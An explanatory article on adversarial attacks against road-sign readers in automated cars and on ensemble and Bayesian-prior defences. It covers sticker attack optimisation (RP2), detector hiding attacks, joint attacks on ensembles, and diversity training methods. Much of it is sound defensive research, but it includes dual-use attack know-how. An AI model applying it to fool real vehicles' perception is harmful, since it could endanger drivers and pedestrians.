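# Ensembles and Bayesian priors as defences against adversarial misclassification in perception systems

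## How can a stop sign be read as a speed limit, and what defences are proposed?

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use cameras and neural networks to find and read road signs. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using labelled images. These networks rarely misread ordinary signs, but a few well-placed stickers can lead one to output "speed limit" for a stop sign that any driver would still recognise. An input deliberately altered to cause such an error is called an *adversarial example*. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviews a decade of research on the problem. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that stronger attacks have defeated many of the proposed defences.

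Two of the proposed defences are to use several models instead of one and to consider how likely a sign is in its location. For example, a stop sign is much more likely at a residential crossing than on a motorway. It is harder to say whether either defence works against an attacker who plans for it.

### From camera image to sign label

A sign reader uses a *detector* to search the whole camera image and draw boxes around things worth labelling, and a *classifier* to pick a label for the contents of each box from a fixed list. The detector Faster R-CNN proposes boxes first and then labels them, while YOLO, a faster design, does both in one pass.

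For each label k the classifier computes a raw score z_k, known as a logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the scores are 5 for stop, 3 for yield and 1 for speed limit. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. If an alteration raises the speed-limit score to 8 without changing the others, the probability of speed limit rises to 95%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities, the *log-odds margin*, is the difference between their scores. After the alteration, the margin of speed limit over stop is 8 − 5 = 3.

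A network's confidence is the largest of its softmax numbers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a network *calibrated* when its confidence matches the probability that the label is right, so of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The deep networks they tested were overconfident. They traced this partly to training, which can keep lowering its error measure by raising confidence even after the network labels nearly every training image correctly. To correct the overconfidence, they used temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant fitted on held-out images. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still describes this method as standard and highly effective. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so it cannot correct a wrong label.

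*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image networks, unlike older ones, are underconfident on familiar kinds of image. ConvNeXt, a recent network, had an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy on a standard set of web photographs, and temperature scaling cut the gap to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, however, temperature scaling made another model, EVA, worse calibrated.

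Calibration describes averages over a population of images, and an attacker does not draw at random from that population. A network could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary signs and still assign 99% probability to the wrong label on every altered one.

### The stop sign experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built two sign classifiers for the standard demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). LISA-CNN, a small network trained on the 17 most common signs in a US dataset, correctly labelled 91% of its test images. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German benchmark with US stop signs swapped in for the German ones, correctly labelled 95.7% of its test images and 99.4% of 181 stop sign photographs that the team took.

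To design the stickers they wrote an algorithm called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It searches for a pattern δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs x_i of J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* )

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen regions of the sign, and the first term keeps the pattern small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from the attacker's target label y*. The photographs show the sign from many distances and angles and in different light, and T_i turns and scales the pattern to fit each of them. Averaging over the photographs makes the attack work on a physical sign, because a pattern that works in only one photograph is useless against a moving camera. To choose where to put the stickers, the team first ran the search over the whole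 sign with a penalty that favours few changed spots, then placed the mask where the changes were concentrated.

The target label was "Speed Limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "Speed Limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN. In the laboratory, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. On the road, they filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The *attack success rate* is the share of images classified as the target label, counting only positions from which the classifier labelled the unaltered sign correctly.

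| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white "abstract art" stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| "Abstract art" stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The classifiers' confidence in these errors varied widely. With the art stickers, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" between 37% and 79%, and in the closest case "stop" was just behind at 31%. GTSRB-CNN gave "Speed Limit 80" as much as 99%. At 30 feet its second choice was another speed limit at 0.2%, so the odds against "stop" were roughly 500 to one or worse. Reweighting the labels could easily correct the closest LISA-CNN error, but it would be very hard to correct the GTSRB-CNN error at 30 feet this way.

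### Cropped signs and whole scenes

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. A car has to find the sign first, and a group at the University of Illinois doubted that physical attacks would still work with that step included.

In their first paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested altered stop signs printed on A4 paper, not signs with stickers, and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found 29% of the signs altered by one method, compared with 65% of the clean prints. At a metre and a half it found 27% compared with 28%, and they concluded that distance makes the alteration ineffective. The evidence was weaker than the title suggests, because YOLO also missed most of the clean signs at the longer distance, and one attack on a separate sign classifier grew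 stronger as the camera moved back.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied directly to the sticker team in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the team's own images and videos, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that the stickers' original test was easier than it seemed, because tight cropping and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws loose boxes around objects, so the pattern on a sign is shifted and rescaled by the time the detector labels the sign. The two classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where changing a few pixels has a large effect.

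Cropping does not fully explain the misclassifications. Eykholt and colleagues repeated their test with semi-random crops that kept most of the sign in view. LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign in 90% of cases, giving the target label in 70%. GTSRB-CNN misclassified it in 100% of cases, giving the target label in 60%.

Lu's group had claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) did so themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, with stop signs that Faster R-CNN often missed, but they had to change the whole face of the sign drastically. Patterns restricted to a small patch mostly failed. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, had more success with printed signs that kept the white lettering and changed the red area. They drove towards these signs in a car park, with a genuine stop sign alongside.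 Faster R-CNN detected the genuine sign in every frame. In 405 frames of one altered sign, it labelled the sign "person" in 190 and "stop sign" in one, and detected nothing there in the other 214.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to a newer version of YOLO, which divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each. Their algorithm lowers the highest stop sign probability in any box until it falls below the detection threshold. With stickers on a real sign, YOLO missed it in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. With a full poster, the figures were 85.6% and 72.5%.

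The sceptics were right about the original stickers, but that did not mean detectors were safe. The attacks on detectors were mostly *hiding attacks*, in which a real sign goes undetected rather than being misread. Eykholt and colleagues also reported preliminary results for an *appearing attack*, in which stickers cause the detector to report a stop sign that does not exist. Neither experiment produced a speed limit, and neither could have, because both detectors had learned a general list of 80 everyday objects that includes stop signs but not speed limits. Neither detector was the sign reader of a commercial car. Hiding attacks matter for the proposed defences because a second classifier or a prior can overrule a wrong label only if the detector has found the sign.

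Another objection is that nobody would bother with this attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that the stickers are far from subtle, and that it is easier to put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. This argument is persuasive about what vandals are likely to do but less so about the harm, since a confident false speed limit may be worse than no reading if it keeps a fallback from taking over.

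### What the attacker knows, and how to measure a defence

Eykholt and colleagues used a *white-box attack*, meaning they had full access to the classifiers they attacked, including the weights. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send it inputs and observe its outputs. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system.

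*Transfer* means that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, so a black-box attacker can develop an attack on a substitute model. Transfer rates vary widely. The poster that Eykholt and colleagues made for YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of indoor frames and 40.2% of outdoor ones. Chen and colleagues' attack transferred less well. They showed 15 photographs of one altered sign to seven other detectors, and six of the detectors found a stop sign in every photograph.

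*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The public ranking RobustBench lists it beside ordinary accuracy. As *VanillaBench* (2026) explains, the ranking uses a standard set of four attacks to test all models the same way. The figure applies only to attacks within a stated limit, often a change of at most 8/255 in any pixel value, which stickers exceed.

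A defence can also appear more robust than it is because of *gradient masking*. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the model's error fastest. Masking makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so tests overstate the defence's robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on masking. They broke six of these completely and one in part. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen more, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested.

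*Adversarial training* generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. It has held up better than most other defences. On a widely used set of small images, Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% for the best-known version, compared with 0% to 9% for four defences that relied on masking, under the same limit on the size of the alterations. According to NIST, adversarial training requires a good deal of extra computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. In 2018, Chen and colleagues were unsure whether it helps against large, visible alterations.

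### Several models, or knowledge of the place

An *ensemble* is a set of models whose outputs a system combines into one decision, for example by voting or averaging. If one of three classifiers labels a stop sign "speed limit" and the other two label it "stop", a majority vote corrects the error. This defence relies on the models making different mistakes, but several models can be wrong on the same input for the same reason. The transfer of adversarial examples between models is direct evidence of this *shared failure*.

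Voting over time is no substitute for an ensemble, because the same classifier processes the same stickers in every frame. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several video frames before acting. With the art stickers, though, 84.8% of the frames from the moving car were classified as "Speed Limit 45", so a vote would usually confirm the error.

Ensembles are already in commercial use in other fields. NIST describes a detector of fraudulent web pages that combines several models and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used only simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

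The second remedy brings in knowledge from outside the sign. Detectors may already use some of it: when Lu and colleagues cropped the background away from clean photographs, YOLO's detection rate fell from 30% to 11%. A scene prior makes such knowledge explicit, and Bayes' rule says how to combine it with the image. For two rival answers the rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

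An answer's *prior* is its probability before one considers the evidence, and its *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than under another.

A walker hears a deep croak from a large black bird behind some trees. Crows outnumber ravens nine to one in this valley, so the prior odds of a raven are 1 to 9. If a raven is six times as likely as a crow to make that sound, the posterior odds are 6 × 1/9 = 2/3, a probability of 40%. The croak makes a raven more likely than before, but the bird is still more likely to be a crow. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a prior shifts the log-odds margin by a constant. Here the prior contributes −2.2 and the croak +1.8.

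This reasoning holds only if the factor of six is right. If someone is playing raven calls through a loudspeaker, a croak is weaker evidence of a raven, and a walker who keeps multiplying by six will overestimate the chance that a raven is there. An adversarial sign similarly makes a classifier's scores less reliable as evidence. The larger the margin the attacker achieves, the stronger a scene prior must be to outweigh those scores.

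"Bayesian" can also refer to a Bayesian neural network, whose prior is a probability distribution over the network's possible weights. Training on images updates this prior to a posterior distribution, and the system classifies a sign by averaging the outputs of many networks with weights drawn from that posterior. The prior contains no information about where stop signs stand. In operation, the method is closer to an ensemble than to a scene prior, which leaves the network unchanged and reweights its output using what the car knows about its surroundings, such as a map or the type of road.

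## When does adding models reduce the error?

A majority vote is more reliable than a single model if each model is right more than half the time and the models err independently, so that one model's error does not make another's more likely. The French mathematician Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785. Suppose k models vote, with k odd, and each misreads a sign with probability p. The majority is wrong with probability

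P(majority wrong) = sum over all i > k/2 of C(k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(k − i)

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to pick i models out of k.

Suppose five models each misclassify 20% of altered signs, and their errors are independent. The probability that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. For exactly four it is 0.64%, and for all five 0.03%. The majority is therefore wrong about 5.8% of the time, less than a third as often as a single model. The error rate falls to 1.2% with 11 models and 0.1% with 21.

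Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, applied this reasoning to neural networks, and showed that under these conditions the error approaches zero as the number of models grows. The decline is exponential. Let S be the number of wrong models. For any positive t, Markov's inequality gives

P(S ≥ k/2) ≤ E[exp(tS)] / exp(tk/2)

Because the errors are independent, E[exp(tS)] equals (1 − p + p·exp(t))^k. The bound is tightest at t = ln((1 − p)/p), where it equals (2√(p(1 − p)))^k. At p = 0.2 this is 0.8^k, so each additional model reduces the bound on the error by a fifth.

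If each model is wrong more than half the time, majority voting increases the error rate. If a sticker fooled five models independently, each as often as the art stickers fooled LISA-CNN on the road, the majority would be wrong 97% of the time.

The formula slightly overestimates the error when there are many labels, because it counts every wrong reading as a vote for the same wrong label. If two of five models read "stop" and the other three each give a different wrong label, "stop" still has the most votes. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, note that different models rarely give the same wrong label to the same adversarial example. An attacker who steers all the models toward one wrong label removes this advantage.

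### Models that fail together

Now suppose that all five models fail together in 15% of cases, perhaps because they all rely on the same feature of the sign. Each model's error rate stays at 20% if it also fails independently in 5.9% of the remaining cases. The majority is wrong in only 0.19% of those remaining cases, so its overall error rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0019, or about 15.2%. Testing the models one at a time could not distinguish this group from the independent one, whose majority failed 5.8% of the time. Adding more models that share these failures would never bring the error below 15%.

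Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone built ensembles of sign readers. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of the idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a thoroughly checked reference program.

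Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But in 1,255 tests at least two programs failed on the same input, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same errors.

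Voting would still have reduced failures. The failure counts imply that in a randomly chosen group of three programs, two or more would fail together in about 37 tests per million, compared with about 702 failures per million for the average single program. That is a 19-fold reduction, but the rate would have been about one per million if the programs had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result holds for every kind of program, but supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.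 The question has come up again now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes.

Sign readers also share errors when nobody is attacking them. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, tested ensembles on about 30,000 sequences of European road signs, each 11 frames long. A single network that averaged its outputs over the frames read 97.34% of the signs correctly. Averaging five separately trained networks of the same design raised this to 97.64%, at five times the computation. If the networks' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, but the real ensemble was wrong 2.36% of the time. The gain was larger on rare types of sign, where accuracy rose from 87.70% to 89.41%. Meding and colleagues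 got nearly all of the benefit with the computation of one network by running a different member on each frame.

### Why an attacker creates shared failures

Error rates and correlations describe average behaviour over a population of signs, whereas an attacker looks for a single sign that works. Suppose that randomly drawn sticker designs each have a 5.8% chance of fooling the majority, and that they succeed or fail independently. An attacker who has copies of the five models can test 50 designs on a computer, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and anyone can then put that design on a real sign.

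Optimisation is much more efficient than trial and error. Just as RP2 averages over photographs, an attacker can average over models, by searching for the alteration d that maximises

(1/M) × [ J(f_1(x + d), y) + … + J(f_M(x + d), y) ]

Here f_1 to f_M are the members of the ensemble, y is the correct label, and J measures how wrong each member is. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack of this kind on image classifiers. At each of 40 steps, the attack computes which way to change each pixel to raise the average error, moves the pixel slightly that way, and cuts back any change that exceeds the permitted limit. It runs from three random starting points and keeps the best result. Each step needs one gradient per model, so attacking five networks takes roughly five times as much computation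 as attacking one.

The search favours alterations that exploit weaknesses the members share. An alteration needs to fool only three out of five members to win the vote. This problem was already known by 2019. Liu and colleagues cite several attacks that produce one adversarial example for many models, and note that such examples are also more likely to transfer to models the attacker has never seen. Their encouraging results for diverse ensembles came from black-box tests.

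### Voting, averaging and confident errors

The rule for combining the models' outputs determines how much one fooled model affects the result. Suppose the only possible labels are "stop" and "speed limit". Four models give "stop" a probability of 70%, and a fifth, which the attacker has fooled, gives "speed limit" a probability of 99.99%.

Under majority voting, "stop" wins by four votes to one. Averaging the probabilities gives "stop" (4 × 0.70 + 0.0001)/5, or 56%, so it still wins. The third rule averages the log-odds margins. The four correct models each contribute ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of "stop", for a total of 3.39, and the fooled model contributes 9.21 against it. The average margin is −1.16, which gives "speed limit" a probability of 76%.

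The last rule is easy to adopt without noticing, because averaging the raw scores of several networks is equivalent. It also resembles sound Bayesian practice, because Bayes' rule would add up the margins if the five outputs were independent evidence and both labels were equally likely beforehand. But the fooled model's margin reflects the attacker's work, not the appearance of the sign. A margin has no upper limit, so one model can outweigh any number of others. In this example, the fooled model needs a confidence of only about 97% to overturn the other four.

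Voting has its own weakness, because it ignores each model's confidence. In the table's second case, three models give "speed limit" a probability of 51% and two give "stop" a probability of 99%.

| Rule | Four "stop" at 70%, one "speed limit" at 99.99% | Three "speed limit" at 51%, two "stop" at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Stop, 4 to 1 | Speed limit, 3 to 2 |
| Average of probabilities | Stop, 56% | Stop, 69% |
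| Average of log-odds | Speed limit, 76% | Stop, 86% |

Averaging the probabilities gives the right answer in both cases, but only narrowly in the first. If the four correct models had been only 60% sure of "stop", the average for "stop" would have been 48% and the fooled model's answer would have won. Voting is the safer rule against an attacker who can make a minority of the models very confident in a wrong answer, but it gives no protection once the attacker has fooled a majority.

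Some systems give certain models more weight than others, as in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025). Weights can favour the more accurate models, but an attacker who knows the weights can tell which models to target first.

### Requiring agreement

A stricter rule accepts a label only if all the models agree on it, and otherwise *abstains*, giving no reading. An attack that fools each of the five independent models 20% of the time fools all of them with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But all five are right only 33% of the time, so the system abstains on about two thirds of the altered signs.

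Requiring agreement hardly helps when all five models fail together in 15% of cases. They agree on the right label in 63% of cases, disagree in 22%, and agree on a wrong one in 15%, so the error rate falls only from 15.2% to 15.0%. Disagreement can reveal an attack that fools some of the models, but if an attack fools all of them in the same way, their output looks like an ordinary, confident reading.

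The rule also makes the system abstain on nearly 5% of unaltered signs if each of five models classifies 99% of them correctly and their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the system abstains less often, but only because the models are more often wrong on the same signs. The rule also helps an attacker who only wants to stop the car from reading a sign, because fooling one of the five models is enough.

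Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on what the system does when it abstains. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s with a safe fallback. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected itself, and backup procedures let the crew fly on and land safely. A car has no fallback that is safe everywhere. Stopping for a sign it cannot classify reliably may be reasonable at a quiet crossing, but it is dangerous on a motorway.

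### Voting with correlated errors

Real ensembles fall somewhere between full independence and identical failure. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for voting with and without correlation. A *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type whose error, plus any penalty for complexity, is within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable value. These models can be about equally accurate while relying on different features.

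The first theorem concerns a vote among an odd number k of these models. It assumes that the attack fools each one with a probability of at most p, which must be below one half, and that the failures are independent. The bound is the same (2√(p(1 − p)))^k as before. The second theorem allows a correlation of up to ρ between the failures of any two models:

P(majority wrong) ≤ V / (V + k(½ − p)²), where V = p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

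The proof compares the spread in the number of fooled models with the distance between its average and a majority. If errors are independent, the variance grows in proportion to k, the number of models, while the squared distance grows in proportion to k², so the bound shrinks towards zero. Correlation adds a term to the variance that also grows in proportion to k², so the bound levels off.

At p = 0.2, even a small correlation of 0.1 keeps the upper bound on the majority's error from falling below 15%, however many models vote. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound cannot fall below 47%. The true error can be much lower than the bound. For the five models with the 15% shared failure, which have a correlation of about 0.71, the theorem's upper bound is 58%, but the majority's actual error was 15.2%.

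The theorems treat p and ρ as fixed, but an attacker can change both. A joint attack makes each model more likely to fail, and makes it more likely that they all fail on the same input. If it pushes p above one half, neither theorem applies. Some designers try to reduce the correlation by training the members to fail differently, or by adding a very different kind of model, such as one that processes both images and text. Others choose the members at random, so that the attacker doesn't know which ones will be used.

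Hsu and colleagues' experiments mostly test another use of diverse models, in which the operator switches to a different model after an attack on the current one is discovered. The replacement can do better than the attacked model only on inputs where the two disagree, so their error rates on the altered inputs cannot differ by more than the share of those inputs on which they give different answers.

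They tested this on six datasets of tabular records, such as credit and criminal justice data, using small decision trees. On each dataset they found between about 100,000 and 1.5 million nearly equivalent trees, attacked the best one, and ran the others on the altered records. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to withstand the attack better. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four datasets and weaker on the other two.

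An attacker's obvious response is to target several trees at once. Hsu and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and that there may be no alteration that fools many diverse trees. They also report that switching still worked when they tested such attacks. The argument about computation is weaker for sign readers, because neural networks, unlike decision trees, supply gradients that an attacker can use.

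### How many attacks does a group of models withstand?

Average error rates can hide shared weaknesses, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count the distinct attacks needed to defeat a group of models. They call their measure *systemic adversarial robustness*, or SAR. For M models, an original input, a limit on the alterations and a target share c of the models, it is defined as

SAR_c = (1/M) × the smallest number of altered inputs that together fool at least a share c of the models

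A model counts as fooled if at least one of the altered inputs fools it. With 20 models and a target of 85%, the attacker has to fool 17. If a single altered image fools all 17, SAR is 1/20, or 0.05. If each of the 17 needs its own image, SAR is 17/20, or 0.85. When no set of permitted alterations reaches the target, SAR is 1 by definition.

To defeat a majority vote, an attacker must find a single input that fools most of the ensemble's members. Such an input exists exactly when SAR equals 1/M for a target just over one half.

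Computing SAR exactly is infeasible in general, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They attack all the models jointly, set aside those that the resulting input fools, and repeat this with the rest until they reach the target. The result can only overestimate the true SAR, since a better attack might need fewer inputs. Even if every joint attack were the best possible, the estimate for 17 models could be up to 3.8 times the true value. A high estimate is therefore evidence that the models are diverse, but not proof.

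They tried the measure on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, using three pools of 20 classifiers:

- In the low-diversity pool, every model was the same simple network with the same training data, and only the random starting weights differed.
- The medium-diversity pool kept the same network but varied the selection of training images, the distortions applied to them and other training settings.
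- The high-diversity pool also varied the type of network, with 16 convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, and four simple ones.

When the attack could change each pixel by at most 5% of its range, the high-diversity pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR stayed higher as the limit increased. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the individual models as similarly robust across pools. But the pools differed in more than diversity, because the models in the high-diversity pool were also more accurate, at 99.2% on average compared with 98.0% and 98.3%, and most were convolutional. The altered images were also digits with small pixel changes, which are very different from road signs with stickers.

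A second experiment tested *distillation*, in which models learn from the outputs of a teacher model. A larger network labelled 240,000 images of digits, and the 20 models of the high-diversity pool trained on those labels. The number of distinct attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed. Learning from the same teacher had given the models more weaknesses in common, even though their structures differed.

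The same thing happened with language models. For eight models from five developers, the average number of distinct attacks needed to defeat all of them fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after the models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. If distillation affects sign readers in the same way, two networks from different suppliers could share failures because both learned from the same large model's labels, and testing each network separately would not reveal the shared failures.

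## Can models be trained to fail differently?

Ordinary training objectives do not reward differences between the members of an ensemble. Since 2019, several groups have added a term that rewards some kind of difference between them.

Most of their tests use CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. The usual attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a step-by-step attack of the kind Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used. The standard limit is 8/255, or 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but several early tests allowed only 0.01 or 0.02.

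### Four ways to reward diversity

Two networks are less likely to fall for the same wrong label if their second choices differ. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, built a method called ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) on this idea. It trains M networks together to minimise

J(f_1(x), y) + … + J(f_M(x), y) − α·H − β·log D

J is each network's ordinary error on an image x with correct label y, and α and β set the strength of the added terms. To compute D, ADP removes the correct label's probability from each network's output and rescales the remaining probabilities into a vector of length one. D is the square of the volume these vectors span, so it is 1 when they are at right angles to each other and 0 when two of them coincide. H is the entropy of the averaged output, which grows as the probabilities become more even.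 Without H, training would push the correct label's probability towards 100%, leaving no probability on the other labels for the diversity term to redistribute.

With three networks and ten labels, each network would ideally spread its leftover probability over three wrong labels that the other two ignore. If all three are 70% sure that a picture shows a dog, one might give 10% each to car, frog and ship, while another gives 10% each to plane, truck and cat. In Pang and colleagues' tests, ADP raised robust accuracy under PGD from 23.4% to 48.4% at a limit of 0.01. The ensemble's error on unaltered images also fell, from 6.8% to 6.6%.

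ADP controls what the networks output on the training images, but not how those outputs change when an attacker alters the pixels. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients instead. If two networks' gradients point the same way, a change that raises one network's error also raises the other's. Their gradient alignment loss, GAL, penalises this:

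average of J over the members + λ·log( sum over all pairs a, b of exp(cos(g_a, g_b)) )

The cosine of two gradients g_a and g_b is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine, so training puts the most weight on the most similar pair.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against transfer attacks, which they developed on a separate ensemble. With five networks of a small standard design called ResNet-20, an ordinary ensemble had 8.6% robust accuracy under the strongest of five attacks, and the GAL ensemble had 50.0%. GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

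Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tried to separate the patterns that the members rely on. Their starting point was the idea of *non-robust features*, which are patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to a person and change easily. Networks trained on the same data tend to pick up the same ones. DVERGE extracts such features from one network and teaches the others not to respond to them:

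1. Take two training images, for example a ship and a dog.
2. Alter the ship slightly, until the signals in one layer of network A closely match those that the dog produces. The picture still looks like a ship, but A will probably label it "dog".
3. Train networks B and C to label this altered picture "ship".
4. Do the same with B's and C's features, so that every network learns from the weaknesses of all the others.

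Network i therefore minimises

sum over the other members j of J(f_i(x'_j), y_s)

where x'_j is the picture altered to mislead network j, and y_s is what the picture really shows. In adversarial training a network learns from attacks on itself, whereas here it learns from attacks on its partners and may keep weaknesses of its own.

In ensembles trained with DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. When Yang and colleagues trained ensembles with the older methods, this transfer rate was 60% to 70% for ADP, and more than 80% between two of the three members for GAL.

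*TRS* (2021), short for "transferability reduced smooth", explains why GAL's approach falls short. A gradient describes a network only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. Two networks can have gradients at right angles on nearly every image and still have almost identical boundaries between labels, if their gradients turn sharply a short distance away. Networks also need to be *smooth*, meaning that their gradients change little between nearby images. For two members F and G, TRS adds

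λ_a·|cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b·max over nearby images x' of ( ‖g_F(x')‖ + ‖g_G(x')‖ )

The first part favours gradients at right angles to each other, whereas GAL's plain cosine would reward opposite gradients, so that any change that helped one network would hurt the other. The second part searches near each image for the point where the gradients are largest and shrinks them there, which also makes the networks smoother.

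The paper also proves an upper bound on the probability that one alteration of length at most ε makes both networks give the attacker's target label:

P(both fooled) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( L − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

The ξ terms are the networks' average errors on unaltered images, and L is the smallest starting error of either network, measured against the target label. B is the greatest gradient length, S is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients, and β measures how quickly gradients change. Changing the gradients from identical (S = 1) to perpendicular (S = 0) reduces the middle term only from 2εB to about 1.71εB, while halving B halves that term. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive, so it applies only to small alterations.

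### Why low transfer is not enough

In a transfer test, the attack targets only network A, so it never searches for an alteration that fools both A and B.

Suppose network A misreads a sign if someone darkens its upper half by 10 brightness levels, and network B if someone darkens its lower half by 10. Their gradients are at right angles, and an attack on A never fools B, so the transfer rate is zero. But darkening the whole sign by 10 levels fools both. Most of these tests limit the largest change to any pixel, and under that limit an attacker can fool both networks without changing any pixel more than is needed to fool one. If the test instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, the limit must be √2 (about 1.4) times as large to fool both, or √M times as large to fool M such networks.

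He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already found this pattern in practice. They combined three detectors of adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Examples made to evade one of the detectors evaded the other two in only 18% and 21% of cases. The researchers then attacked the classifier and all three detectors together, treating "adversarial" as an eleventh label to avoid. The joint attack evaded them all with an average alteration of length 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended network. Alterations of both sizes were too small to see.

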